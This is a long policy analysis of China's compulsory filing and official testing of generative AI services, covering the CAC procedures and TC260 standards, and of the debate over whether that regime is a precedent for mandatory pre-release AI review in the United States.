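# China's compulsory approval of generative AI as a precedent for mandatory pre-release review

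## What China requires, and what compulsory review can mean

Since 15 August 2023, companies that offer chatbots, image generators and similar services to the public in mainland China have had to assess the security of those services and file them with the state. Officials test many of the services before launch and can hold them back. Other governments, especially the US government, now face proposals to require review of powerful AI models before release. What can they learn from China's experience?

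Compulsory pre-deployment review is any legal duty to submit an AI model or service for review before release, whether or not the reviewer can block the release. This definition covers arrangements that give the state very different amounts of power.

### Notification, access and licence

In the mildest form of compulsory review, a developer only has to notify the authorities. It sends them a description of the product, or its own safety report, and may then launch. Chinese rules from 2018, translated into English in *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (Creemers, 2018), work roughly this way. A company that opens a discussion forum must submit a security report before the forum goes online, and it may write the report itself.

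A law can go further and require developers to give officials the model to test, while leaving the decision to release with the developer. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 outlines a voluntary version. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would allow developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before they share them with other trusted partners. Making this mandatory would give the government compulsory access without a veto over release.

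A licence requirement makes release unlawful until an authority permits it, and the authority can refuse. China has long licensed commercial internet services this way. The rules, in the English text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, give the regulator 60 days to approve or reject an application for an operating permit and require it to explain a rejection in writing. They require only "record-filing" from operators of non-commercial services. Chinese law therefore had separate terms for permission and filing well before anyone had to decide which should apply to chatbots.

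These duties differ in what happens when the regulator does nothing. A firm that only has to notify the regulator can launch anyway, while a firm that needs a licence must wait. Under compulsory access, the developer has to wait for the testing period to end but then decides whether to release, and officials who object to what they found need another legal power to stop it. Proposals can mix these features. The American AI Security Act, a bill of November 2026, would generally require a developer to carry out the reviewing agency's recommendations before deployment, but would let it deploy if the agency missed its deadline.

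### From news feeds to chatbots

China's regulators first built their filing system for recommendation algorithms, not chatbots. In 2017 the Communist Party turned against the news apps of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, because algorithms decided what each user saw and the party feared losing control of the public agenda. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the rules back to that dispute. By the time they took effect on 1 March 2022, they also included provisions on price discrimination and the scheduling of delivery workers.

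Article 24 is the important part for the history of AI review. It applies to providers whose algorithms could sway or mobilise the public. They must file their name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report "within 10 working days of providing services" (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). Because the deadline is counted from launch, this is hardly pre-deployment review by the definition above.

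Article 25 gives the authorities 30 working days to respond. If the papers are complete, they grant the filing and publish a number, which the provider must display. If not, they decline and explain why. The article lists no other ground for refusal. A provider that fails to file gets a warning and an order to correct the failure. It faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and a temporary halt to its updates only if it refuses or the case is serious. Article 27 requires a security assessment "according to relevant State regulations", without naming them.

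Regulators reused the registry within the year in their next set of rules, which covered "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, voices, images or video. Sheehan credits the technology company Tencent with popularising the term as a more harmless-sounding replacement for "deepfakes". Regulators adopted the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they came into force on 10 January 2023.

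AGORA's English text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) repeats the filing duty and extends it to "technical supporters", the firms that supply the technology behind someone else's service. One model can therefore need two filings. The pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, gives the example of the search company Baidu's model ERNIE, which has one filing for the consumer app and website and another for products sold to businesses. Providers must also carry out a security assessment when they launch new products or functions that could influence public opinion. Article 13 makes the weak filing duty much harder to ignore by requiring app stores to check a service's assessments and filings, and to refuse or remove the service if it breaks the rules.

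Both sets of rules have lasted. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an April 2026 survey of China's AI regulation by three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), presents both as current obligations, to which newer rules have been added.

### Article 17

The popularity of ChatGPT prompted a third set of rules. Seven government bodies jointly issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, effective 15 August. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 matters most for review. In the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), it covers services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Their providers must carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions", again unnamed, and complete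 the algorithm filing from the 2022 rules. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that the April draft would have required an assessment from every provider.

The phrase about public opinion therefore determines which providers the article covers. It comes from Article 2 of the 2018 rules, which lists forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short videos, streaming and mini-apps, and any other service that gives people a channel for expressing opinions or could incite the public to take a particular action. Nearly everything on the list lets people talk to one another or to an audience, so a chatbot fits most easily under the final, open-ended clause.

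Creemers takes the rules as a sign that the Chinese government sees the destabilising of public opinion as one of the main cybersecurity dangers. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, thought the rules showed that the government wanted to neutralise the shocks of new technology before they arrive. The 2018 assessment supports both readings. It requires a firm to examine, among other things, how it verifies users' identities, what logs it keeps, how it stops unlawful posts from spreading, how it would assist the police and state security, and what it has done about "the risk of losing control over social mobilization".

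Officials apparently read the phrase broadly, though a narrow reading might leave out a translation tool or a coding assistant. Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, reports that the authorities generally apply it to all public-facing generative AI, including models available through an API. They may also apply it to some products intended only for business customers, but the lawyers were unsure where the boundary lay.

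Article 4 governs what the services may produce. Its first item requires those who provide or use generative AI to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. It also prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, fake or harmful. The other items concern discrimination, intellectual property, personal rights and transparency, so the article is not purely political. None of the items mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control.

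Two further articles require a model's outputs to follow these values. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content, so a company is liable for what its chatbot writes much as a newspaper is for its articles. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model by further training or similar measures, and report the matter to the authorities.

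The Chinese term for the second duty in Article 17 is *bei'an* (备案), or filing, the same term as in the 2022 rules. The article does not use the word "licence". The drafters chose filing for generative AI as such, although a stronger term, "permit", was available. The 2022 rules require a permit for online news services, and under Article 23 of the Interim Measures, providers must obtain any administrative permits that other laws require.

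Even the assessment looks milder in the Chinese text than in some English accounts. The Library of Congress describes Article 17 as requiring firms to apply to the regulator for an assessment. But the Chinese verb (开展) means only "carry out", and the 2018 rules, which the April draft had cited, let a company assess itself or hire someone else to do it. If those rules are still the "relevant state provisions", then on paper a company examines its own service, submits a report before launch, and files its algorithm within ten working days of launch. After studying the report, officials can order the company to repeat the assessment and can inspect its premises, but the text gives them no general power to withhold permission.

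Bit Wise found that, in practice, the authorities had added a second, much stricter procedure that the Interim Measures do not describe, in which officials test the model before launch. One lawyer explained, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." The older procedure, algorithm registration, remains in force and is comparatively easy. The newer one is the generative AI filing, often called large-model filing. A third, lighter procedure, application registration, is for products that directly use a model that has already completed the generative AI filing.

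### The regulator and the standards committee

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content, is in charge of all three. It first came to prominence in 2013 with a crackdown on social media. Telecommunications, police and market regulators share the work under the 2022 rules, but the CAC coordinates them. In 2023 Sheehan judged it the clear leader in Chinese AI governance, adding that its position might weaken as regulation moved away from online content, the area it knows best. The CAC regulated social media posts before it examined chatbots, and an agency that grew out of weapons testing or drug approval would probably have designed a different examination.

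Companies deal mostly with the CAC's local offices. The CAC announced on 17 March 2026 that 48 generative AI services had completed the filing in January and February and that another 46 applications or functions had completed the lighter registration (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026).

The Interim Measures list what these offices should consider but set no standard for passing. The system relies for that on TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. The committee published a guide to labelling AI-generated content in August 2023, ten days after the Measures took effect, and issued its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services* on 29 February 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the requirements cover the training data, the model, the provider's security measures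 and how the assessment is conducted. They explain more about what China's review assesses than Article 17 does.

### Why the comparison became pressing in 2026

For most of this time, officials in Washington could treat the Chinese procedure as a foreign matter. That changed in the spring of 2026, when the American developer Anthropic held back Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in almost all websites. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026), citing the New York Times, says that by early May the White House was considering whether officials should vet such models before release, on a plan modelled on Britain's approach. The June order kept to voluntary access and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but by September senators were negotiating a draft that would let the government stop a release, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block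 unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). After the November midterm elections, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found that voters had apparently given Congress a mandate to act on AI, though nobody could yet tell what form the action would take. By then China had three years of experience with compulsory filings. Some take the regime as proof that a state can review AI services before launch and still have an AI industry. Others take it as a warning that a government with the power to hold back a model will use that power to control speech and reward favoured firms. A third group thinks it is a weak precedent for either view, because Chinese examiners look mainly for prohibited political content, while the American proposals are mostly about cyberattacks and weapons.

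## How a Chinese application is reviewed, and whether approval is a licence

Under Article 17, a Hangzhou start-up that has trained its own chatbot and wants to offer it to the public must assess the security of the service and file the algorithm. It will learn most of the other requirements from the officials who handle its case. No public checklist for the generative AI filing covers every province, according to Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, an August 2026 guide from AppInChina, a consultancy that sells help with such filings. The start-up therefore begins by asking the CAC office in its home province what that office currently wants to see.

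After TC260 published a first draft of its test requirements in October 2023, Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* advised companies to talk to regulators before starting their self-assessments, because officials could ask for changes to the assessment report.

### Which procedure a product needs

The start-up usually begins with algorithm registration, the older and easier procedure. It uploads its business licence and the identity papers of the person responsible for the algorithm to a website, describes the algorithm and the product, and attaches a self-assessment on an official template. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), which compares the Chinese system with a British one, describes the officials' role as a procedural check.

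Many products need only algorithm registration, but a public chatbot must also complete the generative AI filing. Some of Bit Wise's sources said the company starts this second procedure by applying, while others said the CAC always asks for the filing after algorithm registration. The confusion is understandable, since regulators did not use the name "large-model filing" and hinted at a separate procedure only by publishing its results through the provincial offices instead of on the algorithm registry's website. In the summer of 2023, some lawyers called it "security assessment 2.0" because officials were temporarily relying on the assessment from the 2018 rules, in which the police also take part. After the final Measures came out, the CAC alone enforced the filing.

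Whether the start-up could have avoided the full filing depends mainly on whose model it uses and whether it has changed that model. Sabio sorts products roughly as follows.

| How the product uses a model | Procedure, besides any algorithm registration |
|---|---|
| The company has developed its own model | Generative AI filing |
| The company runs an open-weight model itself | Generative AI filing |
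| The company has changed a model's weights, for example by fine-tuning | Generative AI filing |
| The product sends requests to a model already filed in China | Application registration |
| The product combines a filed model with a search of the company's documents | Often application registration, depending on the design and the local office |
| The product sends requests to an overseas model not filed in China | Application registration generally unavailable |
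| Only the company's own staff use the product | Generally neither |

Under the rule on fine-tuning, products that look identical to users can face different procedures. A retailer that writes detailed instructions for an Alibaba model that has already been filed can probably register its shopping assistant as an application, but if it retrains the model on its own customer records, it probably has to go through the full filing.

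### The attachments and the company's own tests

Our start-up has trained its own model, so it needs the full procedure. Bit Wise lists five attachments: a security self-assessment report, the service agreement for the model, the rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords, and a set of test questions. TC260's standard explains how to prepare the last three.

That standard has gone through several versions. Under the February 2024 version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), providers were to test themselves and submit the report with their filing. (English titles vary because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".) The current version, GB/T 45654-2025, is a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization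 Administration of China published it in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). When the national standard was still a draft, it was a recommendation without legal force. Pi and colleagues now consider it the de facto benchmark for the generative AI filing.

Both versions list 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers political content, such as material that undermines national unity or social stability, and the second covers discrimination. The list also includes risks that regulators elsewhere would recognise, such as disclosing personal information and infringing copyright.

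The company's checks begin with its training data. Before collecting text from a website or data supplier, the start-up must check a random sample, and if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not collect from that source. After collection it samples again and applies the same limit. The 2025 standard defines illegal and unhealthy information mainly by 29 of the 31 risks, and lets companies look for it by hand, with keywords or with a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. The start-up must then filter all the data it keeps. It also needs records of where the data came from, such as open-source licences, supplier contracts and permission from users whose inputs it trains on. It must combine any foreign data with domestic data.

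The 2024 version also banned training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. The 2025 data rules omit this ban, although the 5 per cent limit presumably still excludes many of the same sources.

Next, at least 90 per cent of the chatbot's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks, which means up to one in ten may contain a listed risk. The threshold applies to what the model itself produces, before any further processing, so on paper the start-up cannot pass by adding a keyword filter to a model that would otherwise fail.

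The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to draw out illegal content, and it must answer all others. A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese politics would therefore break the standard too. Companies need one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should not, in addition to a general bank of questions about all 31 risks.

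According to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, the draft of May 2024 called for a bank of 2,000 questions and a refusal rate above 95 per cent on those the model should refuse. Developers had to update their questions every month to keep up with changing censorship instructions. The questions for refusal dealt only with the first two groups of risks, politics and discrimination. TC260 gave the same two groups priority in the keyword library. According to Conventus Law, the draft of October 2023 required at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each in the second.

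The start-up runs all these tests itself. The May 2024 draft would have let it hire a testing firm of its choice, but industry insiders cited by Bit Wise said essentially nobody did.

Meeting the published national minimum scores may not be enough. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services for these rules, says that provincial CAC offices often demand higher scores. It recommends a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent. NetEase has a commercial interest in making the process look difficult, and its figures are advice to customers, not official thresholds, but they fit the lawyers' warning that officials may ask for changes to a company's report. The start-up has to find out from its own provincial office what score will satisfy the officials there.

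The paperwork is also the easiest part of the review to evade. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements on data sources are difficult to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies can train on forbidden data and conceal it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation of the 2025 standard, questions how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they replace their models.

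### The officials' tests

A working chatbot is harder to fake. The start-up has to create test accounts so officials can use the product before the public does. Sabio advises companies to give officials access to every relevant function and to have a technical contact ready during the review. He says applications often stall because the written safety assessment describes a control that is missing from the live product or does not work.

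The CAC has not published its questions for chatbots, its test methods or its pass marks. All the insiders who spoke to Bit Wise expected content security to be the main concern. Some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced the tests to other agencies, but Bit Wise could not establish which ones. Sources disagreed about the role of the provincial offices. Some said that these offices run their own tests, others that they only forward the documents to the central CAC, and the practice may differ by province.

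If the officials are dissatisfied, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again, which can take several rounds. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to fail, because a company that does not pass can adjust its model and try again. But some companies may keep repeating this process for a long time. The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many applicants are still waiting or have given up.

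If the start-up passes the review, it receives a filing number, which it must display in the product. The provincial office announces the filing, and the central CAC adds it to a national list.

The CAC apparently stays in contact with providers after their models are approved and launched, much as it does with social media platforms. Providers must also reassess a model after an important update, but the May 2024 draft gave little guidance on which updates count as important. A company that updates its model every few weeks may therefore be unsure which version officials have approved.

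### Sheehan's reading and Zhang's

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy appear to disagree about whether the filing number is a licence. Matt Sheehan, who published a history of China's AI rules in 2023, thinks regulators came to treat registration much like licensing. In a passage that Bit Wise quotes, he says they withheld acceptance "until they felt satisfied with the safety and security of the models". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reports in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that lawyers had observed that many AI companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and no longer needed a licence before launch.

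The two scholars disagree less than these passages suggest. Zhang also writes that China was the first country to impose a "licensing requirement" on generative AI services, and she describes 11 companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, as receiving licences on 31 August 2023. She argues that the requirement became less strict from late 2023. This fits her article's larger argument that Chinese AI law mostly signals support for the industry and that Beijing enforces it leniently. However, her evidence for the change is interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong in December 2023, and she does not say which kinds of company they had in mind.

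Four to six months later, Bit Wise interviewed lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. The lawyers still described test accounts, official tests and repeated fine-tuning, so the strict procedure had survived whatever easing took place in late 2023.

Two parallel procedures explain part of the conflict. A lawyer whose clients needed only algorithm registration could truthfully say that they just had to file some papers, while a lawyer for a chatbot company would have described something much closer to a licence. English-language writers add to the confusion by using "registration" for both procedures, and often for application registration as well.

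This explanation does not cover everything, though. Zhang's lawyers spoke of companies registering their *security assessments* with local CAC offices, but a company following the strict procedure also starts by submitting an assessment and deals with the local office. The important difference is whether a company may launch before officials respond, and Zhang's lawyers seem to have thought that many could. They may have been thinking of businesses that build on somebody else's approved model, or some provincial offices may have been lenient for a while. Bit Wise heard repeatedly that the procedure differed between companies and could change within three months.

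More recent accounts support Sheehan's reading of the full filing. Pi and colleagues call the Chinese system "pre-market approval". They contrast the online check for algorithm registration with the substantive review for large models, in which companies consult local officials in person and officials test the product. They note that the in-person part has no explicit legal basis. But they worked mainly from public documents, and acknowledge that they could not observe how regulators verify companies' submissions or whether regulators have the capacity to do so. Sabio's guide, which is closer to current practice, describes live tests and repeated corrections in 2026, much as the lawyers had two years earlier. His firm benefits if foreign companies find the process daunting, but his account is more credible because it agrees with the earlier interviews.

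Zhang's observation also looks better with time, at least for companies that do not have a model of their own. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and was considering a system in which only high-risk models would undergo the thorough review. In August of that year the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process for large models" and reduce compliance costs. Application registration now spares the officials a full review of every product, but it does so by asking whose model the product uses, not how risky the product is. A medical chatbot that calls a filed model may thus get the lighter treatment, while a poetry generator with its own small model needs the full filing. (Other rules may still apply to the medical chatbot.)

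The registers also suggest that many companies have dealt only with the easy procedure. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 registered algorithms in November 2025, of which about two-thirds, or some 3,900, were generative AI services offered directly to users. Seven months later, according to Sabio, only 988 services had completed the generative AI filing and another 598 products the application registration. The gap is large enough to support this inference, although the counts are not strictly comparable. One company can register several algorithms, and some providers may still have been waiting or may have ignored the second step.

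### Who needs permission

For a company that offers the public its own chatbot, the generative AI filing is very close to a licence in practice, because the company may not launch without it and officials can withhold it.

Pi and colleagues write that deployment without a filing number is illegal, and the authorities do act against unfiled services. Zhang recounts that Apple had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese app store just before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. In 2026 the CAC made missing filings and registrations one of the targets of a nationwide enforcement campaign. According to Sabio, the possible consequences range from a warning to suspension of the AI function or removal of the app.

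Officials can withhold approval without formally rejecting an application, by repeatedly asking for more fine-tuning. While this continues, the effect on the company is the same as a rejection.

In one respect the start-up may be worse off than an applicant for an ordinary licence, because treating approval as a filing (*bei'an*) leaves officials with much of the power of a licensing authority but fewer of its obligations. Regulators must decide on commercial internet permits, and even on algorithm registrations, by a fixed deadline and explain any rejection. Sabio says the generative AI filing has no guaranteed national processing time. If officials never issue a refusal, the company may also have no decision to challenge.

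A company that builds on a filed model can use a lighter route, application registration. It still needs a launch number and remains responsible for its own content controls, user agreements and complaint channels. The local office can also decide that the product does not qualify for this route, so registration is more than a notification. But officials have already approved the most important component, the model, and they gave that approval to the company that filed it.

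This arrangement favours models that have passed the Chinese review, most of which are Chinese. The 2024 version of the standard explicitly required providers building on another company's foundation model to use one that had been filed. Bit Wise reports that the May 2024 draft dropped this clause, which some had read as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama. A service that connects directly to an unfiled overseas model still generally cannot use application registration, and the full filing may require extensive technical evidence from the overseas developer. Foreign companies can nevertheless complete the filing. In July 2026 the CAC named Apple Intelligence among seven newly filed services that run on users' own devices.

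"Licence" is too strong a word when a company needs only algorithm registration. Officials mainly check the paperwork, and they have no comparable rounds of testing during which they could hold the product back. Some app stores do ask for the registration number, however, so an app without one may never reach its users.

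## The case that China shows compulsory review can work

By mid-2026, nearly a thousand generative AI services had completed the full Chinese filing. Some Western writers think this already answers a common American objection that a country will cripple its AI industry and lose the race to China if it makes developers wait for officials.

Madeline Carr argues that China already has rules, assessments, filings, technical standards and government oversight for AI. Her article in The Conversation, *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026), appeared in late September 2026 in reply to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei wanted to start with independent evaluators inside AI companies, move on to regulation and coordination among democracies, and eventually reach global agreements that included China. Carr objects that this plan treats China as the difficult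 last participant in a system that the US and its allies must build first.

Writers who argue from China's example draw on three claims. The first is that a large AI industry already operates under review before launch. The second is that Chinese developers have kept releasing competitive models, so review need not make a country fall behind in AI. The third is that other governments can adopt the administrative method without the political content. Each claim could be true without the others, and few writers defend all three.

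### An industry that already waits for approval

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that, whatever one thinks of the content controls, Beijing has shown that "pre-deployment review can ...". Their main evidence is that more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025.

Graylin and Rosenwasser reject the belief, which they think is common in Washington, that China does not regulate AI and that American rules would therefore be unilateral disarmament. The leading American labs long said something similar. Graylin and Rosenwasser recall that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued at the World Economic Forum that they could not slow down because China would not.

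The Chinese record is close to decisive against that belief, because Chinese companies have to pass the tests, whether or not the tests are any good. Alibaba has a heavier legal duty to test before deployment than OpenAI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the two companies' requirements "quite different" in a New York Times report of February 2026, republished as The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026).

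Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate how much the review covers. They say that every public-facing service must pass a security assessment and complete the filing before deployment, which leaves out the lighter application registration. But companies that offer the public their own models do face the full procedure, and they matter most for the comparison.

Bailey and Huang make a broader claim in *The EU and China Are Taking the Lead on AI Regulation*, published by the American consumer group Public Citizen. They conclude that the EU and China show it is "practicable to adopt and implement AI regulation". Their article gives little support to compulsory testing by officials, because this conclusion is about regulation in general and they praise the European approach partly for letting companies assess some systems themselves.

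In all these versions, the argument is that compulsory review must be possible because China has done it. China's experience proves that a state can set up a review, staff it and process hundreds of models, but not that the review would catch a dangerous one. The CAC's list of approved services would look much the same whether its tests were excellent or worthless. To judge the tests, outsiders would need to know which models officials held back and what they had found, but the government publishes only successful filings.

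Singer contrasted China's rules, which focus more on information control and data protection, with California's new AI law, which requires companies to plan for an AI system that escapes human control or causes a large number of deaths. His remark supports the advocates in that Alibaba has to do more before launch than OpenAI, but it also weakens their case because much of the extra work concerns other dangers.

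One reply is that a government able to enforce the wrong tests could also enforce better ones. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument about China. Chinese regulators already make companies prove that their models can withstand a list of 31 content risks. The post argues that they could also make companies write safety policies for their most advanced models and test whether those models would help someone build a biological weapon.

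This is persuasive evidence that a state can compel companies to submit to review. A company that hands over test accounts for a review of political content could do the same for a review of biological risks. It is less persuasive about detection, since officials who can recognise a forbidden answer may not know how to recognise a dangerous capability. The post's author would take the substance of the review from "Western-style" safety policies and use China as proof that a state can enforce it.

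### Staying in the race

In September 2024, Californian lawmakers had just passed a bill to make AI companies liable for severe harm, and an open letter from entrepreneurs and researchers warned that it would let countries like China take the lead. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, replied in the Taipei Times that China had been advancing rapidly "in spite of heavy-handed oversight" and American efforts to cut off its access to critical components. She called China an excuse for avoiding oversight. But her lessons were mostly about other measures, such as China's deepfake rules and its court rulings on copyright and cloned voices, and she mentioned the safety tests for generative AI only briefly. She recommended narrow laws against known risks and closer work with industry on the more distant ones.

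Sheehan (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that China had largely caught up with the United States during four years under the world's most burdensome AI regulations. When the Interim Measures took effect in 2023, the best Chinese models were far behind and seemed likely to fall further back. Instead, Chinese companies began to produce models that rivalled American ones in capability and beat them in efficiency. Sheehan was writing in June 2026, the day after Trump signed an executive order that provided for 30 days of voluntary testing. Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier version, which provided for 90 days, saying that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

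Advocates of American regulation once argued from nearly the opposite facts. In a 2023 Foreign Affairs essay, summarised in CSET's *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that the fear of regulation letting China overtake the United States was overblown, because Chinese developers lagged behind and relied heavily on American research. The three also noted that these developers already worked under much stricter rules than their American competitors, and suspected that the rules would hold them back.

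The 2023 essay argued that the United States could regulate because China was too far behind to exploit an American slowdown. In 2026, Sheehan argued that it could regulate because China had caught up, and that regulation need not cause much of a slowdown. These arguments don't quite contradict each other, but if the essay was right that strict rules burdened Chinese developers, Sheehan's argument needs another explanation for why they did so well.

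Toner made more specific predictions in Axios' *China races ahead of U.S. on AI regulation* (2023). She expected the rules to push Chinese companies towards products for businesses, which are easier to keep within tight limits, and expected China to struggle to advance the frontier of the field. The first prediction was at least partly right, since Sheehan reports that some companies switched from generative AI to industrial applications. The second is harder to judge, because China did far better than most people expected in 2023, but catching up with the frontier is different from advancing it. Sheehan thinks American companies had regained some of their advantage by mid-2026, and a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) describes the Chinese industry as creatively passive at the frontier and the capability gap as widening.

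Even if China caught up completely, that would not show that the review was only a light burden on its AI industry. Sheehan says that regulation did not cause China's success. He gives much of the credit to its researchers and to the engineering resources of companies such as Alibaba, and thinks that policy matters far less than talent, capital and computing power. If he is right, those strengths could have hidden a considerable burden. The relevant comparison is with a China that had the same researchers but no review, which nobody can observe.

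Looking only at the successful companies also leaves out those that changed course. Some waited several months for a decision, according to Sheehan, and the ones that abandoned generative AI don't appear in any list of competitive Chinese models. Companies that stayed complain too. Zhipu, one of the country's leading AI start-ups, filed to list its shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of more than $6 billion, which supports the advocates' case, but it also warned investors that complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations was a substantial burden.

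Some of the success also took place outside the review. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a large platform that passes users' requests to different models. But the CAC did not have to approve services that foreign companies run on Chinese models for foreign customers, so these figures are better evidence of the quality of the models than of the burden of the review.

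The regime that the industry survived may also not have been very strict. Zhang thought in 2024 that lenient regulation might be giving Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, at the risk of accidents later. The Star describes a draft of the 2023 rules that would have required all training data to comply with the state's information controls, which would have set companies back by months. The final version concentrated on what the public could see. Singer's explanation is that the Communist Party's legitimacy depends on economic growth, so it does not want its AI rules to stall growth or scare away investors. The more China's success owes to this restraint, the weaker it is as evidence that a strict review would work in other countries.

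Chinese regulators have been less accommodating with self-driving cars. Carmakers expected the government to approve certain autonomous systems in 2025 and had begun preparing to mass-produce the vehicles. Then three students died in a crash while using Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode, and regulators slowed the approvals, making the industry wait. Cars go through a different approval procedure from generative AI, but the officials were worried about physical harm, as the American advocates of AI testing are.

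Sheehan has a good reply to most of this. He judged that neither the June order nor the other American measures then under serious consideration came close to the compliance burden in China. Many simply gave the government a way to check what companies said about their own models. American companies also have far more capital and computing power than Chinese ones. If Chinese developers could stay competitive under the heavier burden, American developers can probably bear the lighter one, even if the Chinese review was expensive.

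This argument works well for a 30-day test that leaves the decision with the developer. It is weaker support for a power to block releases, which American senators were discussing by September, because the burden of a veto depends on how often officials use it and how long they take.

An advocate can accept that China's review is lenient and call that good design. Sheehan describes an official Chinese slogan, "small, fast, flexible", for issuing narrow rules quickly, leaving many details to technical standards, and revising both with experience. Thorbecke credits the regulators with dropping some of their most daunting requirements after hearing from industry. This defence is reasonable, but a government that makes its review easier to pass also has to show that the review still catches what it was set up to find.

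### Taking the method without the politics

Sheehan had already made the third claim in 2023, when he argued that countries that reject the content of a Chinese rule can still learn from its structure and find out whether it is technically feasible. He listed disclosure requirements, ways of auditing models and technical performance standards as tools that could serve authoritarian control of speech in one country and democratic oversight of automated decisions in another. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* expresses the same hope in its title. In the ChinaFile discussion, a contributor writes that even governments with different goals may learn from China "which levers work and which don't".

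Sheehan most values the practice that regulators get from working directly with companies. When Chinese regulators began meeting companies about their algorithms in 2022, they had only a crude understanding of the technology. They learned what to ask over years of writing test procedures and going over the results with companies. Sheehan says this has made enforcement more streamlined and reasonable. He sees CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that has tested models with OpenAI and Anthropic, as the nearest American equivalent, and he wants more of that direct contact.

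Other governments can also learn from China's mistakes, such as trying to require that a model never say anything false. The April 2023 draft required both training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", which Sheehan called a potentially insurmountable hurdle for a chatbot. The final rules were significantly less restrictive.

The aims of China's review can be partly separated from its politics, but the procedure is harder to separate. War on the Rocks notes that China and the United States both want to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, while other Chinese aims serve the Communist Party. Thorbecke concedes that autocracy makes it much easier to impose strict rules. Chinese officials can hold a chatbot back without ever formally refusing it. This discretion lets them run a review while its standards are still changing, but a country with strong courts would find it the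 hardest part to copy.

Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators in September 2026 were discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model. Companies would be able to challenge the decision there, and the agency would have to state its standard and defend it before a judge. China offers little experience of review under that constraint. This narrows the claim that China shows compulsory review can work, though it is consistent with Sheehan's view that Washington shouldn't simply imitate Beijing. A registry, technical standards that officials can revise and a staff that learns by testing all look transferable, but the open-ended power to withhold approval seems to depend on a legal system that permits it.

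### Advocates who argue from other precedents

Those who hold up China as an example are mostly China specialists, policy analysts and columnists. Prominent advocates of mandatory testing tend to point to other regulators, above all the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale. MIT News reports that Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, wants experts at an AI version of the FDA to approve potentially dangerous products before launch. According to openparliament.ca, he told Canadian parliamentarians that such standards follow naturally from treating AI companies like other companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that in June 2026 Amodei also endorsed FDA-style testing, with government power to block unsafe releases.

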